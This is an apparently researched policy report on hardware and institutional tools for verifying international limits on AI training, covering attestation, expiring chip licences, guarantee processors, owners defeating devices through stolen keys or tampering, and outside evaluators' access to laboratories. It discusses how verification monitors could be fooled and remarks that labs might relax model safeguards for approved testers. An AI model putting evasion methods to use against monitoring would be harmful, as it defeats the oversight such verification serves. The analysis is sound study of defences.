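Lucid Computing, a start-up, is building software that runs in the isolated area and checks the workload there. According to Free Times' *U.S. Bans Anthropic Models*, the software can confirm whether a particular model is running or whether the chip is training, and it gives outsiders only a yes or no. The weights and the users' conversations stay inside. Lucid's *Confidential Computing & TEEs* says the attestation covers hashes of the model's weights, the code that performs the checks, the surrounding software and the settings.

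Lucid Computing's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* describes a larger system that does not rely on the isolated area alone. The company is fitting it to two servers with eight H100s each at a government-funded research institute. The operator provides a signed list of jobs, and the system then goes through these steps:

1. A separate control card starts before the server does, checks the firmware of the other components and signs readings of the power use.
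2. The isolated areas on the main processor and the AI chips report which software and which model they have loaded.
3. A programmable network card limits the traffic and records measurements of it, but not its contents.
4. Another computer in the cluster compares all this with the list of jobs and the agreed rules.
5. That computer issues a signed receipt, which contains a hash of the previous receipt so that nobody can remove one from the series.

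Lucid wants to estimate computation from the power readings to within 10%. An error of that size hardly matters on 16 chips, but if it persisted at a site with 100,000 H100s, it could hide the work of 10,000 chips.

The testing may be the most useful part of the project, because few verification tools have been tested by people whose job was to break them. The institute will plan attacks on the system without showing Lucid Computing the plan, and both must publish the results even if the system fails. Lucid says the project's result is "not a treaty-grade verification stack" and that nobody has worked out how to scale from two servers to a hundred thousand chips.

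### Licences that run out

A chip can also stop working unless someone renews its permission. Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*, worked out the simplest version of this idea, called offline licensing. A regulator issues a small signed file for each chip. It contains the chip's identity, a licence number and an allowance of clock cycles, the ticks that pace the chip's calculations. In operation:

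1. The chip looks for a licence when it starts.
2. It checks that the regulator's signature is valid, that the licence names this chip and that its number is higher than that of any licence the chip has used before.
3. It records the number permanently and adds the allowance to a meter.
4. The meter counts down while the chip works.
5. At zero, the chip stops and looks for another licence.

Petrie's example licence allows 10¹⁵ cycles, which a chip running at 1.7 billion cycles a second would use up in about a week. The owner can load the licence file by hand, so the chip needs no connection to the regulator. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes a milder version in which a chip without a licence runs at reduced capacity.

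The regulator cannot use the licence to tell training from inference, so on its own the licence only lets the regulator switch chips off remotely. But it makes inspections more powerful, because if an owner cannot produce a chip that inspectors ask to see, the regulator can stop renewing the chip's licence, which makes the chip useless wherever it is.

How quickly a regulator could stop the chips depends on how long each licence lasts. To prevent reuse, Petrie suggests recording each licence in memory that the chip can write only once. He thinks existing chips may have only tens or hundreds of bits of this memory to spare. If a chip has room to record 100 licences over five years, each must last at least 18 days. A cluster of 100,000 H100s could then run for up to 18 days after the regulator stopped issuing licences, and perform about 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Owners might also save up licences, so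 Petrie suggests that, before issuing new ones, the regulator should demand an attestation that the chip has used its old ones.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) proposes extending this kind of control so that chips could shut themselves down if they detect tampering or enter an unauthorised area. These features would supplement export controls, and the paper does not assume perfect security. Even unreliable features would hinder a smuggler who needs cheap working chips, but a state with its own laboratories would be harder to stop.

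### FlexHEG

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) describes the most ambitious design, FlexHEG, which puts a second, smaller processor next to each AI chip and seals both in a protective enclosure. This "guarantee processor" reads the data and instructions that enter and leave the AI chip. Its design would be public so that every party could examine it.

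To measure a training run, the guarantee processors would pass receipts along with the data:

1. Each processor counts the FLOP that its chip contributes to an intermediate result.
2. It signs a receipt and sends it with the result to the next chip.
3. The next processor adds its own count.
4. At the end, the processors trace the receipts back to the random starting weights and add them up.
5. They issue a certificate that reveals only the agreed fact.

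If three chips contributed 2, 3 and 4 × 10²⁰ FLOP, the certificate could reveal only that the total was below 10²¹. Because the guarantee processor can also certify that its chip was idle, the receipts for a whole site should add up to the site's full capacity. This would close the gap left by an ordinary isolated area.

The parties could use FlexHEG only for reporting, or they could also have it enforce rules, for example by blocking a training run above the limit until several governments have signed an approval. If it enforced rules, a chip might have to install a signed update every three months or stop working. If someone opened the enclosure, the device would erase its keys and, if the parties wanted this, destroy the AI chip by burning out tiny fuses.

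David Dalrymple, one of the paper's co-authors, originally conceived of FlexHEG as chips that would enforce the rules perfectly and never send information to anyone. The paper concludes that at least the first versions could not achieve this. A chip cannot determine whether someone is searching for a software flaw to repair it or to exploit it. The original idea also required flawless protection, which nobody could honestly promise for a new device. Early versions would therefore need occasional inspections, and inspectors would need a register of where the devices are.

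In *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Petrie and Aarne (2025) estimate that adding the processor to all the leading AI chip designs might take 1 to 4 years, and that older chips would remain useful for frontier work for another 2.7 to 3.9 years, for a total of 3.7 to 7.9 years from the day manufacturers start. Engineers could save time by replacing the network card, which handles traffic between servers. Amazon already substitutes its own. Scher and Thiergart think one retrofitted version could be ready in under two years.

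| | Lucid's system | Offline licence | FlexHEG |
|---|---|---|---|
| What goes in | List of jobs, attestations, power and network readings | A licence signed by the regulator | The chip's data traffic and the agreed rules |
| What comes out | A signed receipt | A chip that works or stops | A certificate, or a blocked job |
| Development time | 18 months for a tested prototype | 3 to 6 months for firmware, 2 to 4 years for stronger hardware | Under 2 years for a retrofit, 3.7 to 7.9 years if built in |
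| Chips already sold | Yes, with added cards | Yes, by firmware update if they have the right security features | Yes, in the retrofitted version |

These estimates all come from people who want the technology to exist. The licence has the shortest schedule because it does the least. Petrie thinks the H100 probably has the features a licence needs, judging from Nvidia's public documents. But only Nvidia can sign firmware for its chips, so no outside group could install licences without its help. Retrofits depend less on the chip maker, though someone would have to install them in every server and make sure nobody removed them.

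### Chips in the hands of their owner

All three designs assume that owners cannot defeat a device in their own building. Manufacturers developed isolated areas mainly to protect against threats such as a dishonest administrator or another customer running hostile software on the same machine. Cameras and locked cages were supposed to keep those people away from the hardware, but under an agreement the cheat may be the owner of the building.

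Researchers have broken the isolated areas in commercial chips many times, including through physical access to the machine, and Gloria Z considers it relatively easy for a state to steal keys this way. Chip makers can often fix flaws in software. But Nvidia's confidential computing has the same limit as its key protection. Petrie and Aarne note that, as of April 2025, Nvidia did not claim that confidential computing could withstand sophisticated physical tampering. That is reasonable for a product that protects cloud customers, but a treaty would need stronger assurance.

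An owner with a stolen key could sign a false statement about any program. This helps the owner less if the attack has to be repeated on every chip. If each attack cost as much as the chip, about $31,000, breaking 1,000 chips would cost $31 million. Those chips could perform 10²⁴ FLOP in a month. Breaking 100,000 chips would cost $3.1 billion and would be much harder to keep secret. Physical protection therefore works better under a high compute threshold than a low one, as long as no cheaper attack works on all the chips at once.

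A sealed enclosure would make physical attacks even harder. IBM and a company called Private Machines sell small security devices with the highest American rating for physical protection, and nobody has publicly broken the current models. But researchers broke an older IBM device, and nobody outside government knows how the current ones would fare against a state. The enclosure would also have to release the large amount of heat that AI chips produce without leaving openings for tools.

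For reporting, the enclosure only has to show that someone opened it. Inspectors who checked a sample of devices would be likely to catch a cheat who had opened thousands. Enforcement is more demanding, because a government that has decided to leave the agreement openly does not care about broken seals. The enclosure would have to disable the chip before an attacker got through.

### Chips from a rival country

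Even a perfect enclosure would not protect a country from the chip's manufacturer. Anyone who can certify keys for the manufacturer can produce valid attestations without owning a chip. If the American government could compel Nvidia to do this, attestations from American data centres would prove little to China. A back door in the hardware could also let the manufacturer's government read a customer's data or disable the machine.

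In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged back doors in the H20, a chip that Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market. Free Times links the summons to proposals by American lawmakers to track chips and disable them remotely. Nvidia replied that its chips contained no back doors or kill switches. It also opposed adding any, arguing that a kill switch would give hackers and hostile governments a single weak point to attack.

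Nvidia had a commercial interest in saying so, but the argument is serious for any licence that a single regulator controls. That regulator could shut off the chips in a rival country's hospitals and banks as well as its AI laboratories, and anyone who stole its signing key could issue unlimited licences. Petrie suggests requiring signatures from several regulators, for instance two out of three. No government could then issue licences alone, or stop the chips by refusing to sign. The FlexHEG design also keeps the self-destruct mechanism separate from the guarantee processor, so that nobody can trigger it remotely. If the parties used FlexHEG only for reporting, they could leave out the off switch.

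To deal with back doors, Petrie, Aarne and colleagues propose that the parties inspect the design together. The manufacturer would hand over the plans and source code, and experts from the other side would review each design decision and investigate anything without a good explanation. Inspectors would then take chips at random from the stock and check them against the plans in a laboratory, which would destroy the chips. If 1% of the chips were different, a sample of about 300 would have a 95% chance of including at least one of them. A sample that size would cost roughly $9 million at the 2025 price of an H100.

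Even if the sample includes an altered chip, however, inspectors may not recognise it. Baker and colleagues say that comparing a scanned chip with its plans still needs research, and a scan of the layout would miss the altered materials that Cankaya warns about. Nvidia would also have to show its most valuable designs to a competitor's government. Checking only the guarantee processor would be easier, because it is small, does not need to be fast and contains few trade secrets. Open designs for security chips already exist, and Gloria Z notes that some have been used in commercial products, including Google's Chromebook laptops.

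The parties could also avoid relying on any one manufacturer. Petrie and Aarne suggest placing three guarantee processors from different makers on the same device, giving them identical instructions and accepting any result that at least two agree on. If the United States, China and a third country each supplied one, no country could falsify a certificate alone. But each extra supplier adds another chance of sabotage, and two of the three could still conspire.

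A more cautious approach would treat the AI chip as untrusted and rely on taps and sensors that both sides have vetted. Baker and colleagues think this may be the best way to make existing hardware verifiable, since some chips may be too insecure for any other method and would otherwise need replacing. The external devices record less of the computation, so the parties would give up some precision in exchange for equipment they can examine. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues expect that governments moving to FlexHEG would also begin with the imperfect features already in data centres, back them up with inspections and intelligence, and replace them once an internationally approved design was ready.

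## What outside organisations need from laboratories, chip makers and compute owners

Most of the tools described so far are prototypes, simulations or paper designs. To turn them into equipment that rival governments would rely on, their builders need many more colleagues and access to things other people own, such as data centres, firmware and records of real training runs.

### A small field

Perrigo (2026), in *The People Building a Way to Slow Down the AI Race*, described the builders as a small group of engineers. Tim Fist of the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, said in Center for Humane Technology's *We Need AI Treaties. This is How We Get Them* that there were "definitely less than 50" people on the engineering side, and that he was fairly sure he had dealt with nearly all of them. He also said that many thousands of people already have the right skills, for instance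 from testing whether attackers can extract a secret key from a chip.

Much of the hardware work happens in small companies such as Amodo and Lucid Computing, while RAND, MIRI and Epoch AI mostly supply analysis. Universities also contribute. The report by Harack and colleagues has authors from more than 20 institutions, including Oxford, Stanford, Harvard and the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, which works on nuclear arms control, but being listed as an author doesn't mean someone works on verification full-time.

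The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from powerful technologies, started a two-day workshop that brought about 40 people to Berkeley. Cankaya's *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector* reports that the verification field is tiny and short of talent and money. It lacks data-centre network engineers, cryptographers, arms-control veterans and hardware specialists from high-frequency trading, among others. Workshop participants also found essentially no community in mainland China working on verification for AI treaties, which is a serious gap because the Chinese government would want its own experts to take any foreign device apart.

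The money comes partly from foundations and governments. Open Philanthropy, a large American funder, has invited proposals for improving outside evaluators' access to AI companies, and a government funds the institute that will attack Lucid's testbed. Fist expects industry to do most of the work eventually. The laboratories that develop frontier models could easily afford it. When he spoke, they had expressed concern but made no commitments.

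### Access by type of work

Groups that search satellite images or estimate chip numbers need the least help. Epoch AI built its catalogue largely from public sources, although sales records from chip makers would improve its estimates. Groups that physically inspect chips need the owners' consent and a large staff. Fist estimates that it would take about 10,000 inspections a year to be 90% confident that the world's roughly 20 million AI chips are where they should be. By comparison, the International Atomic Energy Agency carries out about 3,000 inspections a year. If each inspection covered one randomly chosen chip and about 4,600 chips were missing, 10,000 inspections would have a 90% chance of finding at least one missing chip.

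| Work | What outsiders need | Who can supply it |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite search and chip accounting | Images, permits and company reports, ideally also sales records | Mostly public sources, plus chip makers |
| Re-running and proving computations | Several types of chip and a model with public weights | Cloud companies |
| Network taps and power probes | Chips and cables they can physically modify | Owners of small clusters |
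| Tests at realistic scale | Power readings and network traffic from real training runs | Laboratories and large cloud companies |
| Features inside the chip | Security documentation and signed firmware | Chip makers |

Rented chips are enough for many early experiments. For example, a group could test whether computations on one type of chip match re-runs on another by renting three eight-chip servers for a week, each with a different generation of chip. This would use 4,032 chip-hours and cost about $12,000 at an assumed price of $3 per chip-hour. The table applies the same price to other tests.

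| Experiment | Chip-hours | Cost at $3 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Tee and Happel's 480 fingerprint runs | 0.4 | $1 |
| 1,000 proofs with FlashProve, plus the commitment to the weights | 3.2 | $10 |
| 16 chips for 18 months, as in Lucid's testbed | 210,000 | $630,000 |
| 1,000 chips for 29 days | 700,000 | $2.1 million |
| 100,000 chips for one day | 2.4 million | $7.2 million |

The first two would be cheap even at ten times the price, so salaries are the main cost of such work. Buying Lucid's 16 chips would cost about $500,000 at the 2025 price, which is less than renting them for 18 months.

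Buying chips also gives a group physical access to the hardware. A cloud customer usually can't clamp a probe around a power cable or splice a tap into an optical fibre, so groups that work on physical devices need their own chips or an owner who will let them do this. According to Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, the company is building its pilot on a rack of Nvidia H200s.

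Participants at the Berkeley workshop thought small demonstrations built with off-the-shelf parts could come close to the equipment a treaty would need. Engineers could build network taps with a smartNIC, a network card with its own processor, which makes experiments easier. An FPGA, a chip whose circuits they can rearrange after manufacture, offers better security.

### What only the large companies can supply

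These tests don't show whether the methods work on a frontier training run. Kimpson and colleagues tested their power meter on simulated data, Gargiulo and Kulp recorded a single chip, and Rahman and Tajdari used at most eight chips. A verification group is unlikely to rent 100,000 chips to test a method at frontier scale.

A laboratory could help at almost no cost by recording the power use of a training run it already planned to do. At two readings a second, a 29-day run produces about five million numbers, which would fit in a 40-megabyte file. The laboratory might hesitate because the recording would show when the run began and ended and how long each training step took. It could wait a year before releasing the file, or keep the file and let testers run their programs on it.

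Builders of network taps have a harder request, because they need to know how a laboratory will encrypt its internal traffic. At the workshop they found that taps might conflict with Security Level 5, a standard for protecting AI models against the most capable states. If a laboratory encrypts all traffic between its machines, a tap records only scrambled data. The participants discussed ways around this, but laboratories would have to plan for them when designing their networks.

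Engineers also need to know which claims they will have to check. Amodo lists three possible ones: that certain chips are doing only inference, that the model in use is one that passed certain tests, and that training follows agreed code and data. Some tools help check several of these claims and others only one. Amodo wants governments and laboratories to say which claims matter most, because the field is too small to spend two years on the wrong one.

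Chip makers control when a change to the chip itself can be introduced. Fist says they must finalise the design change about a year before production starts, and that another year or more passes before the new chips make up most of the world's compute. Even a finished design would therefore take at least two years to have much effect. He also says many people at frontier laboratories expect AI systems to be able to build their own successors within 18 months. If they are right, the first agreement would have to rely on today's chips.

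Outside researchers would need permission from only a few owners to run tests at data centres. Fist estimates that large American cloud companies such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google use about 70% of the world's AI chips. These companies already collect the kind of readings that Rahman and Tajdari used to recognise training. A cloud company could let outside researchers test the method on jobs whose purpose the company already knows.

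### Frontier models as research labour

Laboratories also have better AI models than the people who would inspect those laboratories. Anthropic, for example, finished training three unreleased models between July and October 2026. Models now write software and help with mathematics, so the gap could affect how fast each side works. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic employees with access to the company's most capable internal model rated themselves about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, double what staff had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5.

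Taken literally, the ratings imply that 50 verification engineers could do the work of 300 with Mythos 5 and 600 with the internal model. But the ratings come from informal polls and interviews, and people often misjudge their own speed. METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier AI models, estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before October 2025. That estimate doesn't measure speed at individual tasks, but it suggests that a twelvefold gain in such speed produces a much smaller gain in results.

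The gap matters most in tests where one side attacks a device and the other defends it. Before an agreement, outside experts would search a tap's software for flaws and fix any they found. If the data centre's owner later searched the same software with a stronger model, it might find flaws the experts had missed. Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, put the doubling time of AI capabilities in cybersecurity at five months. At that rate, testers whose model was five months behind would face an attacker with twice the capability.

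Paying for access doesn't close this gap, because the strongest models are not on sale. Mowshowitz emphasises in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the speed-up at Anthropic is clear only when its unreleased models are included. Safeguards can also be an obstacle, since a model that refuses to help hackers may refuse to help an engineer who is attacking a seal with its maker's permission. Laboratories could give approved testers early access and relax the safeguards for them.

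METR's review of Anthropic is a small precedent for free access. METR took no payment but used free tokens from the company, mostly to analyse data, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Such gifts cost a laboratory little, but an examiner that uses the examined company's own model for analysis may be revealing the examiner's notes to that company, unless the terms rule this out.

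### Examining a host

A company that gives evaluators access can also withdraw it or choose what they see. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they assess and should not depend on it financially or operationally. METR's review is a good test of how far this independence protects an evaluator's judgement.

METR's staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, the equivalent of about two and a half people working full time. They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing capacity and staffing. But Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that they did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models.

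The terms let Anthropic remove any non-public information from the published report. In return, METR could disclose that Anthropic had removed something and whether METR's findings depended on the removed material. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

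Readers therefore have to take much of the argument on trust. In METR's central estimate, benchmark scores were growing 1.9 times as fast as before October 2025. Other analyses of the same kind of data gave 1.1 to 2.9 times, and including other companies' models gave 1.4. The redacted evidence might help outsiders choose among these figures, although METR says much of it had several plausible interpretations.

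Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, defended the redactions in a statement that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could have shown other developers how to go faster, which would have increased the risks METR was studying. A government under inspection could make the same argument for withholding details from inspectors.

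METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but said the models had plausibly crossed the company's own early-warning threshold. METR published this while Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public. This is good evidence that an examiner can contradict a company that gives it access, but it is only one case, and it doesn't show what would happen if a laboratory disliked the findings and refused the next visit.

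Rival governments would be harder to convince than American readers. Janet Egan of the Center for a New American Security, who spoke alongside Fist in the Center for Humane Technology interview, illustrates this with a trade dispute. After Australia called for an inquiry into the origins of COVID-19 in 2020, China held up Australian goods, including live lobsters that it said contained traces of metals. Australia tested the lobsters and found no problem, but its tests did not settle the dispute. Egan therefore wants experts from third countries to confirm that verification tools work, because neither the US nor China could easily dismiss them as working for the other.

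### Evaluators inside the laboratories

In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI both promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies with the same access as an employee. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives the main argument for this, which is that outsiders often see only the finished model shortly before its release, while some of the worst risks arise earlier, when a company uses the model internally. Apollo, which tests AI models for deception, says that tests of the finished model could not have caught the problem behind the attack on Hugging Face. Limits on training are hard to verify for a similar reason, because a finished model doesn't reveal how much compute was used to train it.

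Anthropic announced in October that it had begun giving a METR team this kind of access. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* describes three levels of evaluator:

- **Lowest level.** Groups such as SecureBio, a biosafety organisation, carry out narrow reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish.
- **Middle level.** Evaluators receive more information and can publish without permission.
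- **Highest level.** METR, so far the only member, has six researchers with company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors.

Anthropic has given up the right to block METR's publications at this level. It can ask for removals only in narrow categories, such as customer data, legal advice and details of a model's architecture. METR may describe what is missing and say whether it thinks the removal was justified. These terms are better than those of the eleven-week review, which McCandlish says was a separate project.

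Verifying Anthropic's compute depends largely on how the company treats its training records. Anthropic gives compute and training information as examples of what it can't share publicly. An embedded evaluator could still compare the internal records with what the company declared to inspectors, and publish only whether they matched. The evaluator could also watch engineers install a power meter or a tap, and confirm that the test covered a real training run.

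Six people could do only a little of this. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs argues that the six will spend most of their time keeping up with Anthropic's documents. Anthropic compares its arrangement to the inspectors whom regulators place in large banks, but Krell points out that banks get much bigger teams, whose staff rotate. He calls the arrangement a pilot and thinks the number of evaluators should grow with the models' capabilities.

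OpenAI has been more cautious. On 16 November it signed agreements with four outside assessors, including Apollo Research, METR and Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praises the choice of assessors but argues that the agreements do not give them the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised. OpenAI says instead that the agreements fulfil its commitments under the White House accord.

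METR now works with both companies, which makes it less dependent on either one but means that a mistake in its methods could affect both reviews. The field has so few experts that it will be hard to give every laboratory a separate examiner.

### Access that a laboratory cannot withdraw

Models with public weights make researchers less dependent on any one company, because nobody can take back a downloaded copy. For example, outsiders can repeat the FlashProve experiment without asking Anthropic, whose Frontier Red Team built the prover with collaborators at EPFL (a Swiss university), MIT and the company StarkWare. The code is free to use, and according to Help Net Security, anyone can run the prover on Llama 4 Maverick with one 80-gigabyte GPU and about 290 gigabytes of ordinary memory.

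PYMNTS's *Anthropic Develops Tools to Confirm AI Models' Identities* (2026) reports that Anthropic also hopes the work will lead to tools for auditors and regulators. Public code makes it less of a concern that a laboratory is building the tools that would check it, provided someone independent does the checking. Experts still have to check the Lean statements by hand, and the prover itself has not been verified with machine-checked proofs.

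Closed models are harder to study this way. Cankaya gives the example of Kimi, a Chinese model with public weights, whose developer offers a tool for checking whether other companies serve the model correctly. The tool works because anyone can run a genuine copy for comparison. For a closed model, a trusted third party or secure hardware would have to confirm that the copy is genuine. Researchers can develop their methods on public models, but they need a laboratory's help to find out whether those methods work on its closed models.

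A government could buy 1,000 H100s as public compute for about $31 million and let researchers cut cables, install taps and try to break them. A cluster of that size is large enough to test enforcement of the strictest proposed limit at full scale, but not of the more permissive ones. Researchers would also depend on the government that owned the site, which might not welcome proof that its preferred method fails.

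Governments have funded verification research before. Amodo points to Project Vela, the American government's programme for detecting nuclear tests, as a model for AI verification. Egan recalls that a RAND physicist and others once argued that seismic sensors could not reliably tell an underground nuclear test from an earthquake, which slowed progress towards a test ban. Researchers improved the technology anyway, and the network that monitors for nuclear tests has since detected all six of North Korea's.

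Laws could give outside organisations a right to access that is now voluntary, but current American proposals concentrate on reporting. The FRONTIER Act, a July 2026 bill described by Fist and colleagues, would require developers to send the Commerce Department regular confidential summaries of the risks from their internal use of AI, and to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. These duties would inform officials but would not give outside engineers access to data centres. Fist and colleagues want companies to publish general information about how they build their models voluntarily, but oppose requiring it.

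Even without a new law, customers and investors could press AI companies to accept audits. Miles Brundage left OpenAI to found AVERI, an independent non-profit that works on auditing AI companies. In an interview with Lawfare, he discussed insurance, purchasing rules and investor pressure as ways to spread audits. An insurer could, for example, offer lower premiums to a company that accepted them. AVERI has also proposed a scale of assurance levels, from basic transparency up to verification good enough for a treaty. Companies could start at the lowest level while engineers develop the tools needed for the highest.

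The Institute for Progress's 23 recommendations from August 2026 cover seven areas, including verification. The institute wants the United States to speed up work on technologies that would allow agreements between parties who distrust each other. Fist and colleagues are not certain that slowing AI would do more good than harm, so they favour measures that cost little or bring clear benefits even if automated AI research turns out not to be dangerous. Cheap prototypes would meet those criteria more easily than new hardware in every chip.

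For chip makers, Fist suggests making export rules conditional on verification features. The United States now restricts exports mainly by chip performance. It could allow sales of a powerful chip to more countries if the chip had these features, starting with location checks. Nvidia would then earn money from the features instead of only bearing their cost. China might be less enthusiastic, since the reward would come from the US government.

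Fist proposes a trial in which OpenAI and Anthropic set up a data centre, train some models and try to prove claims about the work to each other. This would give engineers real traffic at a useful scale, and each company would have a strong motive to catch mistakes. It would also test whether the tools keep secrets, because each company would be eager to learn how the other trains its models.

The United States and the Soviet Union worked under similar conditions when they jointly built an X-ray scanner to verify a treaty on shorter-range nuclear missiles. They installed it at Soviet missile factories, where, by Fist's account, it scanned every rail car that left and measured the diameter of the missile inside. The diameter was enough to identify a banned type without revealing the rest of the design.

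## How much delay the tools could secure, and on what terms states might accept them

Verification tools can make a limit on AI training credible enough for rivals to accept, but they do not slow development by themselves. Similarly, a treaty removed Soviet missiles, and the X-ray scanner that inspectors used on rail cars gave Washington a reason to believe that Moscow was complying. How long a training limit delays frontier AI depends on what a party that cheated could finish before the others found and stopped the work.

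### How far a cheat could get

If a hidden site has a 10% chance of being discovered each month, the chance that it stays hidden for a year is 0.9¹², or about 28%. A cheat may need less than a year to train a model, so the table applies the same monthly risk to the training times from the earlier conversion of chips to FLOP.

| Hidden H100s | Banned run | Time needed | Chance of finishing undiscovered |
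|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 10²⁶ FLOP | 29 days | 90% |
| 10,000 | 10²⁶ FLOP | 290 days | 37% |
| 10,000 | 10²⁷ FLOP | 8 years | Less than 0.01% |
| 1,000 | 10²⁴ FLOP | 29 days | 90% |
| 100 | 10²⁴ FLOP | 290 days | 37% |

In reality, the risk of detection would vary with the size of the site. A risk of 10% a month may be too low for 100,000 chips and is probably far too high for 100, which fit in a container. At 1% a month, the owner of 100 chips would have about a 90% chance of finishing undetected.

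Construction gives investigators more time. If building the site takes a year at the same monthly risk of discovery, the chance of completing the run falls from 90% to 26% with 100,000 chips, and from 37% to 10% with 10,000. But the other parties also need time to respond. If they take two months to confirm a discovery and stop the work, a site with 10,000 chips has to stay hidden only until two months before its run ends, which raises its chance without construction time from 37% to 45%. The run with 100,000 chips takes only 29 days, so a discovery after it starts would come too late to stop it.

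These odds also determine how large a penalty has to be. Under a rule that Cankaya borrows from cryptography, a 63% chance of getting caught deters a government if the penalty is more than about 1.6 times what it hopes to gain.

### Why a fixed limit wears out

A FLOP limit on training runs becomes looser every year even if nobody cheats, because better algorithms eventually let a permitted run produce a model that once required a run above the limit. Scher and colleagues expect some of this to happen before the agreement they propose could take effect.

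Nobody has settled how fast algorithms improve. In *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, the blogger Scott Alexander estimates that the price of AI inference is falling about 40-fold a year. That price also falls when chips get cheaper or companies accept lower profits, so it is a poor guide to the compute needed for training. The next table instead uses two illustrative rates of improvement. At the low rate, the compute needed for a given capability halves every year, and at the high rate it falls tenfold. The table gives the time until a training run of 10²⁴ FLOP, the strictest proposed limit, could match a model that needs more compute today.

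| Compute needed today | Low rate | High rate |
|---|---|---|
| 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP (DeepSeek-R1) | 2 years | 7 months |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 3.3 years | 1 year |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 6.6 years | 2 years |
| 10²⁷ FLOP | 10 years | 3 years |

The parties could lower the limit as algorithms improved. After a hundredfold cut, the limit would be 10²² FLOP, which 16 H100s can reach in 18 days, and enforcing it would mean finding very small groups of chips. Better algorithms would also help hidden sites. Two years into an agreement, the 290-day run on 10,000 chips would take 73 days if algorithms improved at the low rate and three days at the high one. AI systems that do research themselves would push algorithmic progress towards the high rate.

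Cheaper chips add to the problem. Alexander says the price of computing capacity falls by about 30% a year, so the equivalent of chips that cost $31 million in 2025 would cost about $5 million five years later. A cheat would still have to get the new chips past the register. A cheat could also avoid most of the training by starting from an existing model with public weights. The strictest proposal limits further training of such models to 10²³ FLOP, but 100 H100s could do that much in 29 days.

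Limits on compute may also slow algorithmic progress, because researchers test ideas by training models. A MIRI researcher is pessimistic about this, citing early work in which about two-thirds of recent innovations needed less computing power than 16 H100s provide. Some commenters on AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, the announcement of Plan A, were more hopeful, and one wrote that about 90% of algorithmic progress depends on large amounts of compute. Both could be right if researchers can find an idea with little compute but need a large training run to benefit from it. Another commenter thought that heavy restrictions on the supply of compute alone might add 15 to 30 years of delay in many scenarios, but gave no calculation.

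### Three inspections or seven

In early 1963 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year to verify a ban on nuclear tests, but the United States wanted seven. Seismologists could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake. Inspections would have settled some of the doubtful cases but also given each side a chance to spy. The talks failed, and the treaty that followed left out underground tests. Mark Daley retold the episode in War on the Rocks in August 2026 because he thinks negotiators on AI will face the same difficulty.

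Both numbers were political judgements about how much doubt a government could accept, and Daley stresses that neither came from a seismologist. Suppose there were 50 unexplained tremors a year and one of them was a secret test. Three random inspections would have a 6% chance of finding it, and seven would have a 14% chance. If the harm from getting caught were ten times the benefit of the test, seven inspections would be enough to deter it but three would not. A government that regarded the inspectors as spies would still count the four extra visits as a loss.

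With AI, inspections that provide more assurance likewise expose more secrets. To check that a training run stayed below a threshold, inspectors might ask how many chips a site has, how they are connected and how busy they are. The answers could also reveal how quickly a country can mobilise its computing capacity and which sites do military work. The parties could give inspectors only yes-or-no answers, but even the timing of those answers might reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments.

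Daley thinks better AI makes this harder, because the programs that search records for violations can also search them for secrets. An owner has to consider what a rival might learn from today's records with software available ten years from now. But domestic opponents of the agreement can point to any remaining doubt and demand more access. Daley therefore wants owners to be able to check what inspectors collected, kept and passed on, but considers it unproven that any system could achieve this against a state. Cankaya's network taps follow the same principle by giving the owner a copy of everything they send.

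His example agreement is milder than a ban. The United States and China could keep building larger models, but each would declare every training run above a threshold in advance and let the other monitor it. Both would then have some warning of what the other was doing. Such an agreement makes sense if both expect the race to stay close. But if the leader thinks a short lead could become permanent, giving its rival warning means giving up its advantage. The belief that advanced AI would be decisive is therefore a reason to want a slowdown, but also a reason for the leader to refuse one.

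AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026) proposes giving up most of the secrecy. American and Chinese inspectors would work inside each other's laboratories and could read employees' messages, code and experiment logs, but could not change anything. They could check rules that chip monitoring cannot, such as a ban on letting AI systems do research unsupervised. The inspections could start without new technology because many laboratories already record what their staff and computers do.

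In response to worries about secrecy, the article argues that states can already steal most of what AI companies know by hacking them or bribing employees. That is plausible, but theft takes time and sometimes fails, while inspectors would see nearly everything at once. Easy theft would also help hidden projects, which inspectors inside known laboratories would not see. To find those projects, the proposal still relies on chip sales records, satellite images and electricity data.

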